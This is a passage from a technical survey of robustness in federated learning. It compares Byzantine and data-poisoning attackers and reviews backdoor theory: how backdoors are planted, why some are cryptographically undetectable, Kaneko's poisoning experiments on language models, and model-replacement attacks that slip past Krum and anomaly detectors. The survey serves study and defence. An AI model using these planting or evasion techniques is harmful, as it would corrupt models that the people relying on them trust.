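That matches the upper bound for SMEA up to a constant factor, as long as $f/n$ stays away from a half.

### Why a fixed poisoned data set does less harm

A data-poisoning client can also make training unstable. Suppose three clients, one of them malicious, have gradients 0, −1 and 0.995. With $f=1$, SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.995, and returns about 0.5. Now suppose the first client has 100 examples equal to 0, and one of them changes to −1. Its gradient becomes −0.01, the closest pair becomes −0.01 and −1, and SMEA returns about −0.5. Changing one example therefore reverses the direction of training, even though the malicious client only chose its data in advance.

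For convex losses, Boudou and colleagues prove that this is about as bad as data poisoning can get under SMEA:

$$\beta = 2\gamma C^2T\left(\frac{f}{n-f}+\frac{1}{(n-f)m}\right),$$

with a lower bound of the same order for any $f<n/2$. SMEA averages $n-f$ updates, and the groups it selects in the two runs can differ in at most $f$ members. The members that differ send true gradients, none longer than $C$, so swapping them moves the average by at most $2Cf/(n-f)$. The members common to both groups, malicious or not, compute gradients of a convex loss on data that stay the same apart from the one replaced example. Their part of the step does not push the models apart.

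Byzantine clients are not bound by either restriction. They can send a value of 2 even when no true gradient exceeds 1. They can also react directly to a change in one honest client's example, sending 2 in one run and a million in the other. A poisoning client can react to other clients' data only through the global model it receives.

Neither freedom helps the attackers much in the worst case for the optimisation error, which depends only on how far the server's step is from the honest mean within a single run. In the earlier example with ten clients, where the server could not guarantee an excess loss below 0.125, the two attackers only had to behave like ordinary users with different data, which they could do through data poisoning alone.

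### How large the gap is

Leaving constants aside, the attackers' terms in the bounds for 15 clients are as follows.

| Malicious clients | Data poisoning, $f/(n-f)$ | Byzantine, $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 2.65 | 3.0 |

These are terms in the stability $\beta$, which is only an upper bound on the generalisation error. To compare the errors themselves, Boudou and colleagues construct a case in which the two are proportional. Every honest client's data are fixed except for one client, which holds a single example that is equally likely to be 0 or $-C$. Call the resulting models $w_0$ and $w_C$. With the loss $zw$, this client's loss on new data averages $-C(w_0+w_C)/4$ and its training loss averages $-Cw_C/2$. It is one of $n-f$ honest clients, so the generalisation error is

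$$\frac{C\,(w_C-w_0)}{4(n-f)} .$$

The attack that drives the two models furthest apart therefore causes the largest error. So for some data, some Byzantine attack causes a generalisation error larger than that of every data-poisoning attack by a factor of order $(n-f)/\sqrt{f(n-2f)}$, the ratio in the table.

For a fixed share of malicious clients, this ratio doesn't depend on the number of clients. It is 2.1 at 40 per cent and 5.2 at 49 per cent, and it grows without limit only as the share approaches a half. With 15 clients and plenty of data per client, the explicit Byzantine attack in the proof gives a $\beta$ of at least 1.5 for five attackers and 2.32 for seven, in units of $\gamma C^2T$. The upper limits for poisoning are 1.0 and 1.75 respectively. The proven constants therefore show a gap at this size, but it is well below a factor of two.

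Boudou and colleagues also simulated the construction with 15 clients, one example per client, $\gamma=C=1$, five rounds and between one and seven malicious clients. Under the worst-case poisoning attack, the measured generalisation error was close to the theoretical limit, which is 0.15 for five malicious clients and 0.31 for seven. The Byzantine attackers used the varying client's first gradient to choose a direction, then sent the most extreme value that SMEA would still select. Their attack caused a clearly larger error than poisoning at every number of attackers, including one to four, where the theorem proves no separation. The simulation shows that the bounds are not loose in this setting, but it has one parameter and a linear loss, so it is not evidence about the size of the effect in a neural network.

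### Verifying updates with zero-knowledge proofs

If Byzantine clients are worse because they can send arbitrary updates, the server could try to prevent them from doing so. Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Each client would commit to its data set before training, then attach to every update a proof that it computed the update correctly from that data. A client that multiplied its update by ten, or changed its update after reading another client's, could not produce a valid proof.

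This would reduce Byzantine behaviour to data poisoning. With seven malicious clients out of 15, the attackers' term would fall from 2.65 to 0.875. The proofs cannot show that the data are truthful, so the server would still need a robust rule. Boudou and colleagues did not build such a system. They also mention a simpler measure, capping the length of the combined update, because their attack makes SMEA return vectors longer than any honest gradient.

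### Where the separation is unproven

The theorem requires at least a third of the clients to be Byzantine. Below that, the best lower bound for SMEA has an attackers' term of $f/(n-2f)$, which is less than twice the poisoning term. With three attackers out of 15, the attackers' term is 0.33 and the poisoning term is 0.25. Boudou and colleagues conjecture that this lower bound is tight. When attackers are few, any group of $n-f$ updates that contains all of them must also contain honest updates from both extremes. Those honest updates already give the group a high variance, so the attackers have to send moderate updates or SMEA will drop them. If the conjecture is right, the gap between the two terms is only a constant factor when fewer than a third of the clients are Byzantine. This range matters most in practice, because few operators would expect a third of their clients to be malicious.

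All the lower bounds are for SMEA, and nobody has shown a similar separation for the trimmed mean or the median. The Byzantine lower bound also assumes a loss that is convex but not strongly convex. For neural networks, Boudou and colleagues prove only upper bounds, which require a bounded loss and a learning rate that shrinks over time. The upper bound is smaller for poisoning than for Byzantine clients, but that doesn't prove the error is smaller.

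Stability can also greatly overstate the generalisation error. In the example with ten honest clients and the loss $zw$, suppose each client has 1,000 examples drawn at random from its own distribution. The average of 10,000 values between −1 and 1 typically lies within 0.01 of its expected value. Under the attack above, the model moves at most about $1.5\gamma T$, so the gap between its training loss and its expected loss is typically at most $0.015\gamma T$. The stability constant is a hundred times larger, and collecting more data would not reduce it.

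Boudou and colleagues were partly motivated by earlier experiments in which test accuracy was lower under Byzantine attacks than under data poisoning. Those results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it, because test accuracy also falls when training goes badly, and the poisoning attacks in those experiments may have been weaker than they could have been.

### When honest clients share one distribution

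Some theorems bound the loss on new data directly, without going through stability. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assume that all honest clients draw their examples from the same distribution. The clients draw their data once and reuse them in every round, as in ordinary federated learning. If the expected loss is strongly convex, gradient descent with the trimmed mean ends up within a distance of order

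$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

of the best parameters for new data, ignoring logarithms and the number of parameters. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 examples each, the two terms are 0.02 and 0.01. With 10,000 examples each, they are 0.002 and 0.001. The median has an additional term of order $1/m$ but doesn't require the server to know how many clients may be malicious. Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the two main terms.

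When honest clients share the same distribution, the attackers' influence shrinks as clients collect more data. The honest clients' gradients then differ only through chance, and with $m$ examples each the difference is about $1/\sqrt m$. An attacker has to stay within that spread to have much effect. The construction of Boudou and colleagues instead relies on half the honest clients being at one extreme and half at the other, however much data they hold.

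Yin and colleagues prove their bound by showing that the honest training gradient is close to its expected value at every parameter setting at once. This makes the bound grow with the number of parameters, and for the trimmed mean the growth is proportional. For a network with millions of parameters, the bound is too large to be informative.

Their experiment with handwritten digits used 40 clients, two of which changed every label $y$ in their data to $9-y$. A logistic regression trained by plain averaging reached 88.0 per cent test accuracy without the attack and 76.8 per cent with it. Under the same attack, training with the median reached 87.2 per cent and training with the trimmed mean reached 86.9 per cent. The theorem covers Byzantine clients, but the malicious clients in this test only poisoned their data.

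### When every round brings fresh data

In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) allow honest clients to have different distributions but assume that each draws a new example in every round, so there is no fixed training set to overfit. Every honest gradient is an unbiased estimate of a gradient of the expected loss, so a bound on the optimisation error also bounds the loss on new data.

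They assume that the loss is smooth, that the variance between honest clients' expected gradients is at most $G^2$, and that the squared length of the gradient is always at least $2\mu$ times the excess loss. Strongly convex losses meet this last condition, and so do some that aren't convex. Under these assumptions, they prove that data poisoning alone can force an excess loss of order

$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu},$$

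and that the trimmed mean achieves the same order against Byzantine clients, provided that $f/n$ stays away from a half. Each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, which reduces the noise from using single examples. A server that protects itself against the stronger attacker thus gives up nothing, up to constants, against the weaker one.

Those constants are large. For the earlier example with ten clients, two attackers, $\mu=1$ and $G^2=3$, the upper bound levels off at 36, while the lower bound is 0.125. The result rules out a growing gap between the two kinds of attacker, but one could still be many times more harmful than the other in a given system.

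Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider an attacker who, in addition to fully corrupting $f$ clients, corrupts $b$ of the $m$ examples on each remaining client. For the loss on a fixed training set, this adds an unavoidable error of order $(b/m)\,V^2/\mu$, where $V^2$ bounds the variance of the gradients within a client's own data. Corrupting a tenth of the clients is therefore worse than corrupting a tenth of every client's data if clients differ from one another more than examples within a client do.

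The apparent disagreement about whether Byzantine clients do more harm comes from the following assumptions.

| Result | Honest clients' data | Training examples | Effect of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudou and colleagues | May differ | Fixed and reused | Larger generalisation error from Byzantine clients than from poisoning if $f\ge n/3$ |
| Yin and colleagues | Same distribution | Fixed and reused | Shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$ |
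| Farhadkhani and colleagues | May differ | Fresh every round | Same order for both kinds of attacker |

A phone that trains repeatedly on the same few hundred typed messages fits the first row best. A sensor that continually records new measurements is closer to the third row.

### Training without a server

Decentralised learning has no server, and each client exchanges models with its neighbours in a network. In *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks*, Ye and Ling (2024) use the same split of the excess risk and notion of stability. Each honest client combines the models it receives with a robust rule, such as a trimmed mean. Ye and Ling require the result to stay close to some weighted average of the honest models, with an error proportional to how far apart those models are. They also assume that the honest clients remain connected to one another,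 because attackers could otherwise split them into groups that learn different models.

They conclude that Byzantine clients leave a generalisation error that doesn't vanish even with unlimited training data. This conclusion is better read as a statement about the stability bound. If the number of parameters is fixed and their values are bounded, the training loss approaches the expected loss at every parameter setting as the data grow, so the gap between them vanishes whatever the attackers do. Heterogeneity still prevents the optimisation error from vanishing. But this convergence argument gives no useful guarantee for a large network trained on limited data, and the question of stability remains.

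### The effect of privacy noise

Clients that don't trust the server with their updates can add random noise to them before sending them. Local differential privacy measures the protection this gives. Roughly, replacing one training example can change the probability of any set of messages by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy and requires more noise.

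Noise usually improves stability, because it reduces the influence of each example. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) shows that a little noise can reduce stability when some clients are Byzantine. The noise spreads out the honest updates, so attackers can send more extreme values before SMEA rejects them. At these low noise levels, the stability bound grows in proportion to the noise and, for a high-dimensional model, also with the square root of the number of parameters.

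With enough noise, the effect reverses. The worst-case attack depends on membership inference, which means detecting whether a particular example is in a client's data. In the proof, the attackers behave harmlessly for several rounds while they collect noisy updates, decide whether the example is present, and then choose what to send. As privacy gets stronger, their chance of detecting the example falls towards zero, and a general stability bound becomes useful. If the loss is at most $\ell_{\max}$, any $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private algorithm is uniformly stable with $\beta=\ell_{\max}(e^\epsilon-1+\delta)$. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and negligible $\delta$, this is about a tenth of the maximum loss. For $\epsilon=8$, the bound is vacuous because it is nearly 3,000 times the maximum loss.

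The experiments had seven clients, usually one of them Byzantine, with 200 examples per honest client. For logistic regression on synthetic data and on handwritten digits, the generalisation error rose and then fell as noise increased. A convolutional network on small colour photographs showed a broadly similar pattern, although the theory doesn't cover it and the results were harder to interpret. Boudou and colleagues note that at the privacy levels used in practice, noise usually makes the error worse. The fall at high noise doesn't necessarily mean a better model, since a model that has learned almost nothing performs equally badly on training data and new data.

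### Why stability does not cover triggers

None of these bounds concerns triggers. Uniform stability takes the worst case over every input $z$, including inputs with a trigger, but it compares the losses of two models that were both trained under attack. If the attacker plants the same backdoor whatever the honest data are, both models give the same wrong answer on a triggered input. Their losses are then equal, so training counts as perfectly stable on that input.

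The results of Yin and colleagues and Farhadkhani and colleagues bound the expected loss on data from honest sources, so the rare-trigger argument applies to them unchanged. Zero-knowledge proofs would stop model replacement, because the attacker could not prove that the prescribed training produced the multiplied update, but they would not stop a client that commits to mislabelled photographs with stickers on them and then trains on them as prescribed. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou and colleagues describe backdoors as special cases of the attackers they study, but leave extending their theory to such attacks for future work.

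## Theory of why backdoors exist, whether they can be detected, and what can be certified

A bound on honest loss doesn't rule out a backdoor, but an attack can succeed only if a backdoored model exists and the attacker can steer training towards it. The first condition is better understood in theory than the second. Wang and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, if an evasion attack can fool a neural network on certain inputs, a small change to the network's weights can plant a backdoor on the same inputs.

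### From adversarial examples to backdoors

The theorem covers networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix that never lengthens a vector, then replaces negative results with zero. The attacker has a set $E$ of inputs and wants a particular wrong answer on each. Suppose that every input in $E$ has an adversarial example, which is an altered input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original that produces the wrong answer the attacker wants.

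Now pick a layer $l$ with weights $W_l$. Write down, one row per example, the values that enter this layer for all the ordinary data and all of $E$. The condition is that no row is a combination of the others. Let $\rho$ be the matrix's smallest singular value, which is near zero when some row is almost a combination of the others. Then there are weights $W'_l$ that keep the network's answers on the ordinary data, give the attacker's answer on all of $E$, and satisfy

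$$\|W_l - W'_l\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{|E|}}{\rho}.$$

The proof changes only this layer's weights. The new weights must keep the layer's outputs the same on ordinary data and give each input in $E$ the output that the old weights gave for its adversarial version. The later layers already turn that output into the attacker's answer.

For example, suppose a final layer has two inputs and weights (−0.5, 0.1), and the sign of the score decides the class. An ordinary example enters the layer as (1, 0) and scores −0.5. The attacker's input enters as (0, 1) and scores 0.1. An evasion attack that shifts this input to (0.3, 1) lowers its score to −0.05 and flips the class. Changing the weights to (−0.5, −0.05) instead gives the original input the same score of −0.05, and the ordinary example still scores −0.5. The weights change by 0.15, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.3.

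Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the weights must change, and it grows as the attacker's inputs get closer to ordinary ones. If the ordinary example had entered the layer as (0.1, 1), the weights would have had to change by at least 1.5. This gives attackers another reason to choose unusual inputs.

The condition on the rows is demanding because a layer needs at least as many inputs as there are examples. In one of the image classifiers that Wang and colleagues attack, the last layer has 512 inputs but the training set has 50,000 images, so the theorem can't be applied to that layer with the full training set. The theorem also guarantees unchanged answers only on the listed data. In the example above, the change moves the score of a new honest input that enters the layer as (0.1, 2) from 0.15 to −0.15.

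### Why the weight change may be out of reach

The theorem bounds the length of the weight change, but a robust aggregation rule can also block a change because of its direction. For example, the median blocks the corner-pixel backdoor described earlier, even though an attacker can plant it by changing only one weight.

If the aggregation rule lets small malicious updates through, they may add up over many rounds, or honest training may undo them. The theorem doesn't include an aggregation rule, a number of rounds or honest updates, so it can't show whether the attacker would succeed.

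Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. This is true of a defence that tries to ensure no backdoored weights exist near the current model, but a defence that only keeps training away from such weights doesn't have to solve the problem of adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues leave open whether any defence could stop their attacks.

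### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when a model has enough capacity to learn a backdoor. They study centralised training with two classes, where at least one available classifier labels all honest data correctly. They define memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of inputs on which the learner could fit arbitrary labels without changing any label on honest data. If the learner picks a classifier that fits all its training examples, a backdoor attack exists exactly when this capacity is at least one for the inputs a trigger can produce.

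If 60 of the pixels in a set of 784-pixel images are always black in honest data, a linear classifier for those images has a capacity of at least 60, so an attacker could plant a separate trigger on each of those pixels. Some linear classifiers have zero capacity when the honest data cover the whole input space. Any backdoor region then contains honest inputs, so the backdoor also causes errors on honest data.

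Where there is room for a backdoor, the number of poisoned examples needed doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so a tiny share can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that even one poisoned example can be enough. The attacker points it in a random direction, which in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to all the honest data, and makes it long enough to outweigh that data. With 1,000 honest examples of length at most 1, 10,000 features and a regularisation constant of 1, their formula for linear classification requires a length of about 45. Far shorter examples worked in their experiments on real data.

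Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would catch such an example. A federated server never receives the example, but it can clip the oversized update the example produces, and the theorem does not account for clipping.

### How hard detection is in the worst case

Suppose a defender has the trained network $f$ and a reference $g$ that always gives the right answer. Checking $f$ for a backdoor then means checking whether $f$ and $g$ disagree on any input. Wang and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard, so no efficient method can work for every network unless P = NP.

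They prove it by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". For any such list, they build a small network with one input per variable, whose output rises above zero for some input exactly when all the conditions can be satisfied together. The reference network outputs zero everywhere, so a fast method that could always tell whether the two networks differ would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

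The NP-hardness proof concerns the hardest networks, whereas an attacker has to produce a backdoor by training on real data. Some backdoors are easy to find. If the defender knows that the trigger is a black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a 32 by 32 image, there are 512 patterns and 900 positions. Trying each combination on 100 images takes about 46 million predictions, which is feasible for a small network. The search becomes infeasible if the trigger could be anything, but the proof doesn't show which case a real defender faces. The theorem also assumes a perfect reference $g$, which real defenders don't have.

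A second result concerns searches that follow the gradient from one input to the next. Wang and colleagues construct two functions that are zero, with zero gradient, outside a small region, so a search that starts outside the region has no gradient to follow. The proof in their preprint mistakenly puts the region's boundary at an average input of 1/2, and about half of all random inputs lie beyond that. Moving the boundary to 3/4 repairs the argument. The chance that a random starting input falls inside the region is then at most $e^{-n/8}$ for $n$ input features, or less than one in $10^{50}$ for $n=1{,}000$.

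The repaired result shows that a backdoor can be undetectable by gradient search, but a defender who read the weights would immediately see that the two functions have different thresholds. Real image classifiers also rarely have zero gradients around ordinary images.

### Backdoors planted by whoever runs the training

Cryptography gives stronger results about detection, but these results assume a more powerful attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company controls the whole training process and keeps a secret key, which it can use to slightly alter any loan application so that the model approves it.

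Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the network, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the normal answer. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, so testing the model won't reveal the backdoor. Someone who inspects the weights might notice the checker, but still couldn't produce a trigger.

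The second construction hides the backdoor from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with a fixed, random first layer, where only the last layer is trained. The company draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks normal but contains a hidden direction. Adding a secret vector to an input flips the sign of every feature, which flips the answer. Distinguishing these numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving a lattice problem of the kind that underlies post-quantum cryptography. The company can prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, as long as nobody checks where the random numbers came from.

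An undetectable backdoor is not necessarily useful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that in this second construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Their own construction avoids this problem and works for deep networks, provided that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ values and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The trainer holds a secret vector that, when added to any input, produces a very different input with almost the same output. Finding such a pair of inputs without the secret is provably hard under standard assumptions.

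Here, even with unlimited computing power, a test's chance of flagging a backdoored model exceeds its chance of flagging an honest one by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where the layer compresses $n$ inputs to $m$. For a layer that compresses 10,000 inputs to 100, this bound is about ten percentage points.

Other work in 2026 dropped the fixed random layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends undetectability to standard pre-trained image classifiers, assuming that it is hard to find a hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for modern networks. In experiments, defences that act on the weights failed to stop it. The paper's formal proof covers only an idealised setting, because the exact distribution of trained weights is unknown.

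In federated learning, the server has this much control. A malicious client doesn't choose the architecture or the initial random weights. Under plain averaging, a client can set every weight by replacing the model, but later rounds of training change them again. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never alters it, but their method adds a layer, which a client cannot do. These theorems therefore don't show that a client could plant an undetectable backdoor.

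### What a client can hide in poisoned labels

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result in the opposite direction for clients that only poison their data. The attacker labels examples according to a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and the model trains on them. If the backdoor then works on triggers that weren't in the training data, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, which excludes anything like the signature checker.

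Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models told new triggers from non-triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides stayed at about 50 per cent on new lists, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples.

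The defender needs a representative set of triggers, and getting one may be the hardest part. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. Kaneko used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers and labelled them by watching the backdoored model's responses. When the trigger had one or two strings, this worked as well as knowing the true labels. With three to eight strings it took roughly three times as much data, and with ten it mostly failed.

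The theorem covers only information that enters through labels, so it doesn't apply to a Byzantine client that edits weights directly. It is also about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. A federated server couldn't rerun the training because it doesn't have the honest clients' data, so it would have to train a separate classifier for triggers, as the defender did in the experiments.

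### Checking one input at a time

A defender can also check, as each input arrives, whether the model's answer to it is suspicious. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this defense as a game. The attacker picks a function and a distribution of inputs, then receives a randomly drawn trigger. The attacker must change the function's answer on the trigger while changing at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all answers. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which.

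The defence is to relearn the function from its own answers. The defender samples random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, uses them to predict the answer on the input in question, and compares that prediction with the suspect function's answer. The sample must be large enough to learn from, but small enough that it probably contains no altered answers. Let $d$ be the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex the available functions are. With $m$ samples, the prediction is wrong with probability at most about $d/m$, and the sample contains an altered answer with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. If $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, 32,000 samples keep both bounds near 3 per cent. The defender then repeats the procedure and takes a majority vote.

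With unlimited computing time, this defence works reliably if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, and no method works reliably otherwise. A rare trigger hides a backdoor from accuracy tests but makes this defence easier. The condition is hard to meet for large neural networks because their VC dimension $d$ is enormous. If $d$ is ten million, $\varepsilon$ must be far below one in ten million.

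Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is still possible when computing time is limited, provided the functions are efficient to learn. Under cryptographic assumptions, it is impossible in general for functions computed by reasonably small circuits. Their attacker must use a random trigger, whereas a real attacker can choose one. They impose this restriction because choosing the trigger would make it too easy to insert an undetectable backdoor.

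### Neutralising a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. In later work, Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

One defense in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's outputs. If the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, the average is nearly the same with or without the trigger. This holds for any model, even one built by an attacker. The averaged model stays accurate only if the true answers change smoothly from one input to nearby ones, and adding more noise lowers its accuracy.

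The defender also needs to know how large the trigger can be. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger or make the backdoor resistant to noise. Smoothing offers even less against semantic backdoors, where the trigger is a natural feature such as a racing stripe on a car. The attacker doesn't need to alter the photograph, and the model may give the attacker's answer for every photograph close to it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make the same objection more generally in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, arguing that an attacker can corrupt the answers in a whole neighbourhood of an input without noticeably lowering overall accuracy.

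They propose querying the model on other, random inputs and working out the answer from the results. They illustrate this with a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. Suppose $n=100$ and one of the corrupted sums is 7 + 5. The user picks a random number, say 30, and asks for 7 + 30, 5 − 30 and the sum of the two results. The correct answers are 37, 75 and 12. Each of the three answers has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, so the final answer is right at least 55 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

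The method relies on the structure of addition. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of it work for tasks where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. They don't need to assume anything about the model beyond what they can check. But nobody has shown that recognising photographs or predicting the next word has this kind of structure.

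### Voting among separately trained models

Certified defences guarantee individual predictions instead of the training process. One example is the voting defence from Qiao and colleagues, described earlier. Each model trains on a separate group of clients, so a malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model.

Suppose 21 groups vote on a photograph, with 15 votes for "car" and 6 for "bird". Each corrupted group can switch its vote from "car" to "bird". With four corrupted groups, "car" still wins 11 to 10, but with five it loses 10 to 11. The initial lead of nine is consistent with the general rule that a lead of at least $2k+1$ survives $k$ malicious clients.

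The same calculation applies when an operator sees 15 to 6 and doesn't know whether attackers have already changed some of the votes. If at most four groups are corrupted, undoing their influence changes at most four votes, so "car" would have won anyway. The result also depends on how the losing votes are split. If the six had split evenly between "bird" and "truck", five corrupted groups could bring the result to 10 for "car", 8 for "bird" and 3 for "truck", and "car" would still win.

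This guarantee doesn't depend on what happens inside a corrupted group, so it covers Byzantine clients, and the server can use secure aggregation within each group. But it ensures only that the attackers can't change the prediction. A certified prediction can still be wrong if the trigger also works as an evasion attack on clean models. It can also be wrong on rare but legitimate inputs. For example, if only five of the 21 groups contain clients with photographs of an unusual aircraft, the other 16 can outvote them.

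Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test inputs for which the vote is correct and has a large enough lead. If the 21 models together classify 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the lead is at least nine for 700 of those, the accuracy is 90 per cent and the certified accuracy against four malicious clients is 70 per cent.

According to Qiao and colleagues, splitting the data this way severely reduces accuracy. The limit on how many malicious clients the vote can tolerate is also an absolute number, which is a problem for large systems. If 1 per cent of 10,000 phones are malicious, the server has to plan for 100 corrupted groups. It then needs at least 201 groups, averaging fewer than 50 phones each, and even then it can certify only unanimous votes.

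### Overlapping groups

Qiao and colleagues try to recover some of the lost accuracy by letting groups overlap. In their smallest example, six clients form three pairs, and each of three models trains on two of the pairs, or two thirds of the data. One malicious client corrupts two of the three models, so the majority is wrong. The server can still find the right answer by taking into account which models share clients. If models 1 and 2 predict "bird" and model 3 predicts "car", one client could have corrupted models 1 and 2, but no client could have corrupted model 3 alone. The server therefore chooses "car".

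The construction needs more models as the number of attackers rises. It requires 70 models to withstand four cooperating attackers when each model uses half the clients. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments with digits and small colour photographs, where clients had different data, it clearly outperformed both separate and random groups of clients.

The guarantee assumes that a backdoor succeeds in every model the attacker helps train, and always produces the same wrong class. A Byzantine client can break the first assumption. Suppose the photograph shows a car, and a client that helps train models 1 and 2 attacks only model 1. Model 1 outputs "bird" and the others output "car". By the same reasoning as before, the server attributes the "car" outputs to one client that corrupted models 2 and 3, and chooses "bird". A plain majority vote would have given the right answer. Using the extra data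 therefore means that the guarantee no longer holds against arbitrary behaviour.

### Clipping, noise and smoothing

Another kind of certificate comes from training on all the clients together and using noise to limit their influence. In each round, the server clips every update to length $C$, averages the $n$ updates, and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter. If $k$ clients are malicious, they can shift the average by at most $2kC/n$. Standard results from differential privacy then bound how much the attackers can change the distribution of trained models after $T$ rounds.

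Suppose repeated training runs give class A for some input with probability $p_A$, and the next most common class with probability $p_B$. The attackers cannot change the most likely class if

$$\frac{2kC\sqrt T}{n\sigma} \;<\; \tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The effect grows with $\sqrt T$ instead of $T$ because every round adds fresh noise. The bound holds for Byzantine clients and for any trigger, because it covers everything that the trained model could do.

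If 1,000 clients all take part in 100 rounds, with $C=1$ and $\sigma=0.05$, the left-hand side is $0.4k$. If $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.28, so the certificate covers at most three malicious clients. In a model with a million parameters, the noise added in each round has a length of about 50, while the average update has a length of at most 1, so the model would probably learn very little.

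Estimating the probabilities also requires training many models. Qiao and colleagues similarly object that methods that add noise to the training data may require up to 1,000 models and can correct changes to only a few pixels.

Training once and adding noise only to copies of the finished model takes much less computation. With the same probabilities, the certificate covers any shift in the finished parameters shorter than $1.28\sigma$. To use it, the server needs a limit on how far the attackers could have moved the finished model. Clipping limits the direct effect of their updates to a total of $2kCT/n$, which is 0.6 for three attackers in the example. But honest clients also send different updates once the model has shifted, and in a neural network this can make the shift grow from round to round.

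## Experiments with backdoors against robust aggregation

The certified defences above greatly reduce accuracy or require a lot of computation. These problems are smaller for defences such as robust aggregation rules, limits on the length of updates, and filters that discard suspicious updates. None of these defences comes with a guarantee about triggered inputs, so only experiments can show how well they work. Published results differ widely, largely because researchers make different assumptions about how many clients the attacker controls, how often those clients take part, and how much the attacker knows.

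### Model replacement and the case for clipping

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks, classifying small colour photographs and predicting the next word in Reddit posts. When one attacker was selected in a single round, the global model gave the attacker's answer on all the backdoor inputs. An attacker controlling fewer than 1 per cent of the clients could then keep the backdoor in place without lowering accuracy on the main task. In a word-prediction system with 80,000 clients, eight malicious clients using model replacement reached a 50 per cent success rate. Attackers who only poisoned their data needed 400 clients to reach the same rate.

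Krum made the attack stronger, because an attacker's update doesn't have to outweigh other clients' updates once Krum selects it. Differential privacy, which here meant limiting each client's influence and adding noise, gave partial protection but lowered accuracy on the main task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also got malicious models past anomaly detectors, including one that measured the angle between each client's model and the global model, by training the malicious models to look normal to the detectors.

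The experiments use a lenient criterion for success. An attack counts as successful if the backdoor works well in at least one round, since even a temporary security hole is dangerous.

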